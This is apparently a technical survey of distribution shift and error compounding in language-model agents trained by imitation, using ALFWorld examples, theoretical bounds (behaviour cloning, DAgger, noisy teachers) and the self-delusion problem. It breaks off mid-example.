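# Distribution shift between training and evaluation states in language-model agents trained by imitation

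## Agents trained on demonstrations, and what an intervention changes

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in several turns. In each turn, it issues a command to an environment, such as a code repository, a web browser or a simulated house, and reads the result before issuing the next command. Many agents learn part of this by imitation. Developers record demonstrations, which are runs of the task by an expert (a person or a stronger model), and train the agent's model to reproduce the expert's actions.

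Demonstrations cover only the situations the expert met. An agent can end up in other situations, for which it has no examples, through its own mistakes or because an evaluator changed something during a test. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. It can lead the agent to issue commands that the environment rejects, or commands that the environment accepts but that no longer make sense.

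### The loop, and what counts as the state

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's loop as follows. The agent starts from a task prompt $x$. At turn $t$ it produces an action $a_t$, which may contain reasoning as well as a tool call. The environment executes the action and returns an observation $o_t$. Both go into a record, which the model reads in full before producing $a_{t+1}$. The run, or rollout, ends when the agent issues a finish command or uses up its turns, and a checker then marks it as a success or a failure. The language model is the policy, written $\pi$, which gives each possible action a probability at each turn.

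Li and colleagues define the state at turn $t$ as the prompt plus every earlier action and observation. This makes sense for a language model, which in the plain setup has no memory apart from the text in its context. Two copies of an agent facing the same closed microwave may well act differently if one has a record of just having picked up a mug and the other has a record of three failed attempts to do so.

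The state has to include both the condition of the environment and the full record of earlier actions and observations, because an evaluator can change either one without changing the other. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text version of a simulated house that researchers still use to test agents, keeps its own list of facts, such as that the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed. The agent learns these facts only through the replies it gets, and a closed container hides its contents. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes states in terms of the environment, as page contents or tool outputs accessible to the agent.

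### What behaviour cloning optimises

Behaviour cloning is imitation learning in its plainest form. It looks for the model weights that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is the number of state–action pairs in the demonstrations, $s_i$ is a state the expert reached, and $a_i$ is the action the expert took there. The term $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to that action, although the model reads only the record part of $s_i$. The minus sign turns a high probability into a low loss. If the model assigns the expert's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that pair is about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

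An action is a string of tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the state and the tokens before it. Behaviour cloning is therefore supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, with a mask added to the loss. In *NeoHorse-1* (2026), the mask is meant to include only the model's own outputs in the loss and keep the rest of the record as context. *NeoHorse-1* averages the loss over tokens rather than actions, so a long action weighs more than a short one. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) also train only on the agent's turns, and they report that training on tool replies as well made later results worse.

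Every $s_i$ in the formula is a state from the expert's rollouts. The sum has no term for any other state, so what the policy does in those states depends on how the weights happen to generalise.

Filtering tends to narrow the coverage further. Meta trained *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) to copy a larger model, using only the larger model's runs whose reward exceeded a threshold. Singhal and colleagues discard unfinished runs, malformed tool calls and repetitive loops of file inspection. These filters are sensible ways to avoid teaching bad habits, but they also remove many records of an agent in trouble. Some remain because a successful run can still contain mistakes, which *SWE-Lego* (2026) warns against copying blindly. The recipe for *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) keeps incorrect turns in the context without training on them, so that the model can learn the step that follows a mistake.

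### The mug in the drawer

One ALFWorld task is to heat a mug and put it in the coffee machine. *ECOS* (2026) summarises a successful run in which the agent picks up the mug from a countertop, opens the microwave, heats the mug and moves it to the coffee machine. Suppose an agent has learned from many such demonstrations and now faces a game in which the mug is on a dining table.

ALFWorld reshuffles its objects from game to game, according to a prompt in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), so the mug's starting place varies across demonstrations. But the demonstrations never show the mug moving unless the expert moves it.

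Now the agent walks to the table and reads that mug 1 is on it. Before the next command, the evaluator moves the mug into a closed drawer. The agent issues `take mug 1 from diningtable 1`, and the environment returns "Nothing happens." The command is an invalid action, meaning one that the environment rejects or cannot carry out.

The agent could hardly have chosen a better command at that point, since its record was of exactly the kind the demonstrations contain and the expert would have issued the same command. Scoring should begin with the reply, which is the first unfamiliar part. A competent agent would now look at the table again and start opening drawers, but an agent that has only ever seen `take` succeed may repeat the command. Shridhar and colleagues found that their own deterministic agent tended to repeat a wrong command because the reply to a failed action carries no useful feedback,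 and they had to add a search over alternative commands for such moments. The reply does not even show why the action failed. In a failed run in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent with a hand towel filling its one free slot tries to pick up a bar of soap and gets the same "Nothing happens" that follows an attempt on an object nobody could pick up.

The agent may instead carry on with the usual sequence as if it had the mug, issuing `go to microwave 1` and then `open microwave 1`. Both are inappropriate actions, meaning that the environment accepts them but they are wrong for the current state, since the mug is in the drawer. When the agent finally issues `heat mug 1 with microwave 1` with empty hands, the environment should again reject the action as invalid, since ALFWorld gives "Nothing happens" for any action that fails.

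Invalid actions are easy to count. ALFWorld can list the commands it would currently accept, as *Multi²* (2026) notes, and a program can check each action against that list. Inappropriate actions are harder to count because someone has to decide what the goal required. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) describes an agent that should clean a bar of soap. It finally finds the soap at step 26 but picks up a cloth instead, then correctly cleans and places the cloth. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), an agent has to put two CDs in a safe. It finishes in 18 steps when unperturbed, but under a small random perturbation it delivers one CD, takes it out again, and is still moving CDs at step 50. An evaluator who counted only rejected commands would miss what went wrong in the soap run and the perturbed CD run.

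### Five things an evaluator can change

An intervention is a change that someone makes from outside, before or during a run, such as moving the mug. The five kinds of intervention on agents differ in how much of the change the agent can read.

| What the evaluator changes | Example in the mug task | What the agent can read of it |
|---|---|---|
| Action names and formats | The environment accepts `grab` in place of `take` | A new command list, or only a rejected command |
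| Tool replies | `take` returns an error, or reports success although the mug has not moved | The error or the false report |
| The record | An earlier line now states that the mug is already hot | The edited line, with no sign of the edit |
| The scene | The mug goes into a closed drawer | Nothing, until the agent looks or acts |
| The instruction | The mug should go on a shelf instead of in the coffee machine | The new instruction |

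Published tests use several of these interventions. *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) has one household scenario in which object states change unpredictably during the run, and a harder one in which the goal changes too. In the harder scenario, the destination changes to a shelf while the agent is on its way to put a heated object on a plate.

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) tests agents in an environment whose text feedback uses synonyms for 32 object names, while the simulator and its command interpreter keep the old names. An agent that copies a new name into its next command therefore risks having the command rejected. With this change, the goal-condition score of ReAct, a standard way of prompting a model to alternate reasoning and acting, fell from 55.3 to 30.0. ReAct involves no training on demonstrations, so a drop of that size after an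 intervention does not by itself indicate that imitation is the cause.

### Where the shift comes from, and whether the right action has changed

An agent trained by imitation can leave the demonstrated states through its own actions, without any outside intervention. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* that an imperfect action in an interactive task changes the tool outputs that follow, the information available and the chances of recovery. A wrong action produces a record no expert would have produced, and the agent has to choose its next action from that record, so errors can build up over a long task.

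Li and colleagues looked for this drift in a small coding agent. They ran the agent on 100 software tasks and measured how far its token probabilities differed from the expert model's on the records the agent produced. As fine-tuning on expert runs continued, the distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. They interpret the rise as a sign that expert runs fail to cover the states the agent reaches. That is plausible, though overfitting to the expert runs could produce a similar curve.

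Better imitation reduces the drift that an agent causes through its own errors, since an agent that copied the expert perfectly would, in an undisturbed environment, visit the states the expert visits. It does not remove a shift that an evaluator imposes. In the drawer example, a perfect copy of the expert's recorded behaviour would still reach the table, issue `take`, and receive a reply that no demonstration contains. In practice the two kinds of shift quickly mix, because the agent responds badly to the unfamiliar reply the evaluator caused, and its response creates the next unfamiliar state. Only runs without the intervention can show how much drift the agent would have produced anyway.

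Whether the intervention changes what the agent should do in a given state is a separate question. Under covariate shift, the agent meets different states from those in training, but the right action in each state stays the same. The drawer is an example. After a failed `take`, the agent should search nearby, and that would also have been right in the demonstrations if any of them had reached that point. Demonstrations of searching for a lost mug could therefore fix the problem, at least in principle.

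Changing a rule of the environment can make a demonstrated action wrong even in a familiar state. In ALFWorld, an agent can cool an object with the fridge while the fridge is closed. If an evaluator changes the game so that the fridge must be open first, an agent holding a potato in front of a closed fridge is still in a state that the demonstrations cover well, but the action they teach is now wrong. More demonstrations under the old rule would only make the agent more confident in that action. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) built ALFWorld variants with relocated objects and also variants with altered preconditions for actions. A drop in success after a relocation requires a different remedy from a drop after a new precondition, even if the two drops are similar in size.

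Some interventions can either cause covariate shift or change which command is correct for the same record, depending on whether the agent is told about them. Suppose an intervention makes `grab` the correct command. If the command list includes `grab`, this is covariate shift, because the agent faces a new record from which any careful reader would choose `grab`. If nobody announces the change, the record looks just as it did in training, but the correct command is different.

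### Which agents this describes in 2026

Zhang and colleagues write that most current language agents rely on supervised fine-tuning on expert data because many environments, especially websites, give no reliable signal of success for any other method to use. In the reports that model developers published in 2026, however, imitation is one of several training stages.

The first stage is pretraining on a very large body of text, which according to Singhal and colleagues usually contains almost no agent interactions. Several developers now follow it with a "midtraining" stage that adds some. In the main recipe of Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA, recorded agent runs make up a tenth of the midtraining data, drawn from a collection of more than a million. Then comes the imitation stage proper, in which, as *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* puts it, a small student imitates a costly teacher.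 (The teacher is the expert model that supplies the actions; the student is the model that learns to copy them.)

After training a model on demonstrations, many developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the outcomes of its own attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short fine-tuning phase that sets the response and tool-call formats, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes fine-tuning a separate expert for each domain, improving each with reinforcement learning, and then training a single model on its own outputs with the experts as teachers. Muse Glimmer's training also includes a stage of teacher feedback on the student's own runs.

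An agent with no demonstration of some state may still know how to act in it from earlier training. If a mug is missing, for example, it may search the drawers even though no demonstration included a missing mug, because text about looking for lost things is common. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks before they trained it on any. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B resolved 11.2% of the issues in a standard set of real software problems before training on the teacher's runs, and 22.9% afterwards. Over the same training, the share of runs in which it submitted a patch rose from 52.1% to 97.6%. A fair part of what the demonstrations taught seems to have been finishing the task and submitting a patch.

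Reinforcement learning helps with the agent's own drift because the agent practises in states that its own actions lead to. But it can practise only in states that the training environment produces. If nothing in that environment ever moves a mug, a mug that has been moved to a drawer is still a new situation for the agent. Evidence from Ye and colleagues is consistent with this. Their Qwen2.5-7B agent reached 94.4% on ordinary ALFWorld after reinforcement learning on task success alone, but agents trained in this way did substantially worse on the altered variants. In a breakdown of failed runs, 63.4% of such an agent's actions were repeats, often of an invalid command, and its rate of recovery from errors was zero. An agent trained with reinforcement learning may therefore still fail under interventions, so a tester can't conclude from such a failure that the agent learned by imitation.

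Some agents, most of them smaller open models, are trained only on demonstrations after pretraining. SWE-Lego tests how far fine-tuning alone can go in software work, using 18,000 validated expert runs. Its 8-billion-parameter model resolves 42.2% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and its 32-billion-parameter model resolves 52.6%. The student models in *SWE-Next* (2026) learn from only 3,700 selected runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

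## Predicting how far imitation errors spread

An agent that copies its expert well on the demonstrations will still make some mistakes. How much these lower its performance over a whole run depends mostly on what happens after each one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a mistake changes the states the agent meets next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that the loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the agent does well in the states it reaches itself and its mistakes are recoverable. They tested their methods on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., but the arguments apply to any task with successive actions. *Student-Centered Distillation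 Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) uses the quadratic result to analyse language-model agents.

### From one wrong step to a lost run

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, which the literature calls the horizon. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $e$ be the student's error rate in the expert's states, meaning the probability that the student would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the $T$ steps. Each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (lost). The quadratic bound then follows in four steps:

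1. Until the student first disagrees with the expert, it is where the expert would have been, so the error rate from the demonstrations applies.
2. The chance that the student has disagreed at least once by a given step is at most the sum of its error probabilities up to that step. This sum is never more than $eT$.
3. After the first disagreement, the demonstrations guarantee nothing about the student. In the worst case it loses every remaining step.
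4. The expected loss at each step is therefore at most $eT$, and over $T$ steps it is at most $eT^2$.

With $J$ for the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the student, the result is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + eT^2.$$

The argument assumes that the student runs in the same environment as the expert did and that the cost of each step is at most 1. Errors don't have to be independent.

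Take $e = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, and suppose for now that the student has an independent 1% chance of error at every step. It gets through the run without an error with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. If its first error spoils that step and every later one, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 10.9 \text{ steps}.$$

The bound itself is higher, at 25 steps, because an average error rate doesn't specify when the errors happen. A student with a 50% chance of a wrong first action and no errors afterwards also has an average error rate of 1% over 50 steps, and if a bad start ruins the run, it loses 25 steps on average. This is plausible for a coding agent, which may choose the wrong file at the start and then edit it competently.

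In the linear bound of Ross and colleagues, $e$ is now the error rate on states that the student itself reaches. The bound also adds a quantity, $u$, which is the most that one wrong action can increase the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

To see how it works, imagine a series of runs in which the student acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert finishes. With $k = 0$ the expert does everything, and with $k = T$ the student does. Raising $k$ by one hands a single decision from the expert to the student. If the two agree on that decision, the expected cost stays the same, and if they disagree, it rises by at most $u$. The decision comes up in a state that the student's own actions led to, where the two disagree with average probability $e$. Adding up all $T$ changes gives

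$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe.$$

With $u = 1$, the expected loss in the example is at most half a step.

| What follows a wrong step, with $e = 0.01$ and $T = 50$ | Expected steps lost |
|---|---|
| The student is back on course at the next step | 0.5 |
| Each error costs three steps in all | 1.5 |
| The student loses every later step | 10.9 |
| The student loses every later step, and only the first step is ever wrong | 25 |

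Recoverability depends on the task and the expert. An expert who finds the wrong mug in its hand can put it down, so $u$ is a few steps. An expert who takes over after the student has deleted the only copy of a file may be unable to finish the task. In that case, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one. The linear bound also assumes that the student rarely errs in the states it reaches itself, which training on the expert's states does not ensure. DAgger, the training procedure that Ross and colleagues propose, collects the expert's choice of action in the states the student reaches.

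Most language-model agents are scored only at the end of a run, as a success or a failure, so a run can lose at most one success. The first argument then needs only its first two steps. The success rate falls by at most $eT$, which is 50 percentage points in the example, and by 39 points if errors are independent and any one causes failure. In the linear bound, $u$ becomes the drop in the expert's chance of success after one wrong action. If that drop is 5 points, the student loses at most 2.5 points over 50 steps. A tester who plots success against task length should therefore not expect a quadratic curve, even when errors compound.

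### Whether errors strike independently

The figure of 0.61 depends on a constant error rate and independent errors, and tests of language models on long outputs cast doubt on both. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with a single correct answer at each step. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short sequences and then dropped to zero, more steeply than the exponential decay that independent errors would have produced. In *LongProc* (2025), extrapolating from outputs of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens mostly overestimated accuracy on longer ones, so the error rate per entry was rising. Errors already in the record may have contributed to this rise.

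In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the exponential formula is too pessimistic, because long outputs depend on a few decisive tokens and mistakes elsewhere do little harm. If only five of an agent's 50 actions were decisive, and it had a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it would get all five right with probability 0.95, compared with 0.61 if all 50 were decisive. The exponential formula probably fits tasks like copying a long table, where every entry matters, better than tasks like searching a house, where many detours are harmless. In either case, success on ten-step tasks is a poor basis for calculating success on fifty-step ones.

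Measurements of multi-turn agents show the drift that the quadratic argument allows for. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) converts records of student and expert runs on software tasks into vectors and measures the distance between the two groups at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, even though the student had learned from the expert's runs. A growing distance doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, since two competent programmers would also leave increasingly different records of the same repair. But it does mean that an error rate measured on the expert's late turns describes states unlike those the student meets late in its own runs.

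### States that the demonstrations leave out

The drift discussed so far comes from the student's own actions. When an evaluator imposes a shift, the training loss can be even less informative, because it has no term for states the expert never reached.

Two students can behave identically in every demonstrated state but differently after a failed `take`. One might start opening drawers, while the other repeats the command until it runs out of turns. If no demonstration contains a failed `take`, the two students have equal training losses. They also have equal losses on held-out demonstrations, which come from the same expert in the same environment. Adding more demonstrations of this kind, however many, would not reveal the difference.

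Taken literally, this argument applies to nearly every state a language-model agent meets, because a long record almost never repeats word for word. A tester therefore has to group states into kinds, such as "a command has just failed on an object that was visible one turn earlier", and check whether the demonstrations contain each kind. If a kind is missing, the agent may still behave sensibly in those states because of its pretraining, but the training loss is not evidence that it will.

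Kinds of state that are merely rare are nearly as badly covered. Suppose that states after a failed command make up 0.5% of the demonstrated states, that an evaluator's interventions raise their share to 50%, and that the student's average error rate on the demonstrations is 1%. The average splits into

$$0.01 = 0.005 \times e_{\text{rare}} + 0.995 \times e_{\text{other}}.$$

This equation holds with $e_{\text{rare}} = 1$ and $e_{\text{other}} \approx 0.005$, so a student that is right 99% of the time on the demonstrations may fail in every state that follows a failed command. Its error rate in the test would then be about 50%. The average error rate on the demonstrations would have to be 0.05% or less to guarantee by itself an error rate of 10% or less in the rare states.

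Training with log loss instead of counting errors doesn't help much. If the student gives the right action a probability of only 0.01 in the rare states, its loss there is 4.6, but those states add just 0.023 to the average, which a developer watching the training curve could easily miss.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) generalises the argument. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often a state occurs in the student's runs to how often it occurs in the expert's. If $C$ is finite, behaviour cloning adds a loss of at most $TCue$ or $T^2e$, whichever is smaller. If the student's drift at most doubles how often any state occurs, $C$ is at most 2, and with $u = 1$ the loss in the 50-step example is at most one step. In the rare-state example, $C$ is at least $0.5/0.005 = 100$. Multiplying the 1% error rate by 100 gives 100%, which is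 no guarantee. If the student reaches a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that a moderate $C$ is common in practice, which would explain why plain behaviour cloning often works. They found that behaviour cloning did very well on then-current imitation-learning benchmarks, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to show compounding errors. An evaluator who picks interventions because the demonstrations lack them deliberately raises $C$, so good results in ordinary use are weak evidence of how the agent will do in the test.

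Held-out demonstrations can reveal a weakness in rare states only if they include enough of those states. If rare states make up 0.5% of the total, a sample of 1,000 held-out states contains about five. A student that fails in 30% of such states would still get all five right about 17% of the time. It is better to collect these states deliberately and report the error rate in them separately.

### When longer tasks need no extra demonstrations

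The quadratic bound takes the student's error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a student needs, and found that this number need not depend on the length of the task. They compared offline imitation, which uses a fixed set of expert runs, with online imitation, in which the student acts and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in the states the student reaches. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) classifies supervised fine-tuning of language models as offline imitation, and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own outputs, as online.

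Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with log loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected reward lost} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of expert runs, $R$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that training could produce. $T$ does not appear. The result depends on several conditions:

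- One of the available policies is exactly the expert's. Theorists call this condition realizability.
- The total reward has a maximum that does not grow with the length of the run. A single mark for success meets this condition.
- $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with the length either. It stays roughly constant when one network makes the decisions at every step, as in a language model. With a separate policy for each step, it would grow in proportion to $T$.
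- The demonstrations are independent, complete runs in the environment where the student will act, and training comes close to the lowest possible log loss.
- The expert is deterministic. For an expert that chooses at random among actions, the guaranteed loss shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes about four times as many runs instead of twice as many.

The proof uses the probability that the student and expert disagree anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whether the student acts and the expert only names the action it would take, or the reverse, because both produce the same run until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the student's therefore adds no extra factor of $T$. The loss of reward is at most $R$ times the probability of a disagreement.

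This is consistent with the 50-step calculation, where a student with an independent 1% error rate per step makes at least one error in 39% of its runs. With the same number of runs, demonstrations of a task ten times as long contain ten times as many examples. If the conditions hold, the error rate per step can then be about a tenth as high, which leaves the chance of an error per run unchanged. The older analysis differs because it assumed no such improvement and multiplied the same per-step guarantee by the longer horizon.

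Foster and colleagues also proved that no online method can do better for every set of policies that meets these conditions. When every step earns its own reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to $T$ for a deterministic expert. For a random expert in the same setting, the number of runs needed grows with $T^2$ in the worst case, whether training is online or offline.

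The formula is useful for predicting how the loss scales, but not how large it will be. A model with four billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{64{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Counting them all makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 44 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing with only a few thousand demonstrations. Real networks generalise far better than this count implies, for reasons the bound leaves out.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained students on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. The students lost about as much reward on long runs as on short ones, and slightly less in the Atari game. Each student had the same architecture as its expert, so realizability held by design. In the one language task, a small GPT-2-style model had to close brackets in the right order, and it lost more reward as the sequences got longer.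 Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer bracket sequences require a more complex expert. As evidence, they point out that the size of the expert's weights also grew with length. This explanation is reasonable, but many agent tasks also get more complex as they get longer, so an agent's losses may well grow with length, as the bracket model's did.

### A student that cannot match its teacher

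Realizability is probably the weakest of these assumptions for language-model agents, because developers often train a small student on the runs of a much larger teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the dependence on length comes back when no available policy matches the expert exactly. In one of their examples, with runs of $T$ steps, the best available student differs from the expert by at most $\varepsilon^2$ on a standard measure of the distance between distributions over whole runs, but log-loss training selects a student whose difference is of the order of $\varepsilon^2 T$, capped at a maximum. If the best possible difference were 0.01, the trained student's could be around 0.5 at 50 steps, up to a constant factor.

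A student with lower log loss can still fail more often, because log loss adds up over the steps of a run. One student might copy the expert perfectly on 99% of tasks but give the expert's actions low probability throughout the other 1%. The longer the tasks, the more those few bad runs add to its loss. A second student that is slightly wrong on every task can then have a lower total loss, even though it fails far more often.

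Experiments in simulated robot control also point to this mismatch as a cause. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), students saw less of the environment than their experts did. As runs grew from 50 to 450 steps, behaviour cloning did markedly worse, while DAgger's losses grew more slowly. Foster and colleagues had found that run length mattered little in similar tasks with matched students, so the mismatch may matter more than a shortage of demonstrations. A student coding model too small to follow its teacher's reasoning could be in a similar position, though nobody has shown that the robot results apply to coding.

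Online imitation does not fully remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that minimises a sum of losses over steps, including online methods that do this, can have an error larger than the best possible error by a factor that grows with $T$. But online imitation can also help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule and the second action can correct a bad start. An offline student needs many demonstrations to learn the complicated rule, while an online student can get the first action wrong and quickly learn the correction. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a related result, in which a fixed set of demonstrations lacks necessary information even for a one-step task.

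### Teachers that make mistakes

A student may have the same architecture as its teacher and still do better with online training. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the student's size. They assume that the teacher is a noisy version of a better, clean expert:

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

At each step, the teacher follows the clean expert $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$ with probability $\eta$. The student learns only from the noisy teacher but has to match the clean expert.

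In this setting, offline imitation can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with $T$. Even when the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is known, the learner's mismatch with the clean expert can be larger than its small remaining mismatch with the noisy teacher by a factor of order $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. At 50 steps, this factor is 1.7 for 1% noise, about 240 for 10% and about 110,000 for 20%. For online imitation, the factor is $(1-\eta)^{-2}$, which does not depend on $T$ and is 1.2 at 10% noise.

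The difference comes from which states the data contain. At 10% noise, only about one in 200 50-step runs has no noisy actions. If each noisy action leads permanently away from the clean path, almost no demonstration shows what to do near the end of that path. An online student that has learned the early steps can reach the late ones itself. The teacher's advice there is still wrong 10% of the time, but its earlier errors no longer determine which state the student is in.

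The guarantee that does not depend on $T$ requires that noise not be disproportionately likely to produce actions the clean expert or the student would rarely take. This condition always holds if the clean expert and the student are both deterministic. Without the condition, the number of online runs grows at most polynomially with $T$. Most of the results also assume that the developer knows the noise level and distribution, which is unrealistic. Sriraman and colleagues drop that assumption only when the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread thinly over many actions.

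Neither of the two experiments involved tools or an environment that responds. In the first, small models added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. With a clean teacher, the models learned fastest through supervised fine-tuning. A second, noisy teacher had a 20% chance of error at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error. With this teacher, the models learned nothing through supervised fine-tuning, or through standard on-policy distillation even after more than a million interactions. They reached perfect accuracy with a new variant of on-policy distillation, in which the student always writes its most probable token while collecting advice from the teacher. The second experiment used school-level mathematics problems and a teacher that sampled so randomly that it solved none of them. The student learned only with one version of the new variant.

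These results support part of the theory. Demonstrations from an unreliable teacher failed as expected, but the usual form of online imitation failed too. Asking the teacher about the student's own states was therefore not sufficient, and how the student generated those states also mattered. The noise was extreme, and a developer who keeps only successful runs removes much of it. The exponential penalty applies to a student that should outperform its teacher, whereas a student that faithfully copies a teacher with a 60% success rate will itself succeed about 60% of the time.

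The model predicts that occasional slips by the teacher become a serious problem for offline training of language-model agents once there is typically more than one slip per run, which for a 50-step run means a noise level above 2%. The model leaves out the benefit of demonstrations in which the teacher repairs its own slip, because it assumes that only the clean expert's behaviour is worth learning.

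### Why an intervention falls outside the bounds

All of these guarantees compare a student and an expert in one environment with fixed rules for what happens after each action. This assumption fails if someone moves a mug into a drawer between two turns. A student that meets all of Foster and colleagues' conditions therefore has a guarantee only for runs in which nobody moves a mug between turns. Online imitation does not extend the guarantee to other runs if nobody moves a mug during training.

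The quadratic bound can apply again in the changed environment if the tester remeasures the error rate there. The tester gives the expert the same tasks with the same interventions, then checks how often the student would choose a different action in the states the expert reaches. This error rate may be much higher than the one from the demonstrations, and most of it may come from one or two turns. If the student mishandles the first reply after an intervention half the time and never recovers, its success rate can fall by up to 50 percentage points, even if it is nearly perfect everywhere else. The tester can also use the expert's runs to estimate how much harder the intervention makes the task for a competent agent.

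If an intervention changes the right action, for example by introducing a new rule for the fridge, the expert in this comparison has to know about the change.

Disagreement with an expert can also overstate the damage. If the expert searches drawer 1 before drawer 2, a student that searches them in the opposite order disagrees twice but still finds the mug. Language-model agents differ from experts in many such harmless ways because they reason at length and choose their tools freely, so a high disagreement rate after an intervention is a reason to check how those runs ended before calling them failures.

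## Why observing an action differs from taking it

Most bounds on imitation errors compare a student and an expert who act on the same information, but many experts know more than their students. A program that demonstrates household tasks may have a list of where every object is, so if it walks straight to the third drawer to fetch a mug, the mug is almost certainly there. If a student walks to the third drawer only because it has to start somewhere, its choice is no evidence of where the mug is. The two records look identical up to that point, though, and the student was trained on records in which the choice of drawer was excellent evidence, so it may treat its own choice as evidence too.

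### Conditioning and intervening

Statisticians distinguish between conditioning on an action and intervening on it. Conditioning on an action $a$ treats it as an observed fact, which may be evidence about whatever caused it. The resulting probability of a hidden fact $\theta$ is written $P(\theta \mid a)$. Intervening means setting the action regardless of its usual causes, and the resulting probability is written $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$. For example, a falling barometer needle is evidence of coming rain, but not if someone pushed it down.

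An evaluator who moves a mug intervenes in this sense, and so does an agent whenever it acts without knowing what the expert knew. The agent can still learn from the results of its action, but its choice of that action gives it no new information.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. Recordings of the expert show which box was opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The expert opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and finds a prize in all of them.

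A model that has learned these recordings perfectly gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on this choice, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{1 \times \frac12 + 0 \times \frac12} = 1,$$

where $\theta$ is the number of the box with the prize. The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. This is the right calculation for someone watching the expert. But the model would have opened box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation for its own choice is

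$$P(\theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = \frac{\frac12 \times \frac12}{\frac12 \times \frac12 + \frac12 \times \frac12} = \frac12.$$

The model that conditions on its own action as evidence predicts a prize with certainty, but gets a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. More recordings would not correct it, because the model already predicts the existing ones as well as possible.

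An expert without inside knowledge can leave the same recordings. If the expert guesses and the developer keeps only the runs in which the expert found the prize at the first attempt, every remaining run again shows the expert opening the right box straight away. Filtering for success is common in agent training, and it can make an expert's lucky guesses look like knowledge.

### How a failure can raise confidence

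Self-delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also model a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time, and the others each pay out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a student that doesn't know which arm is best pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

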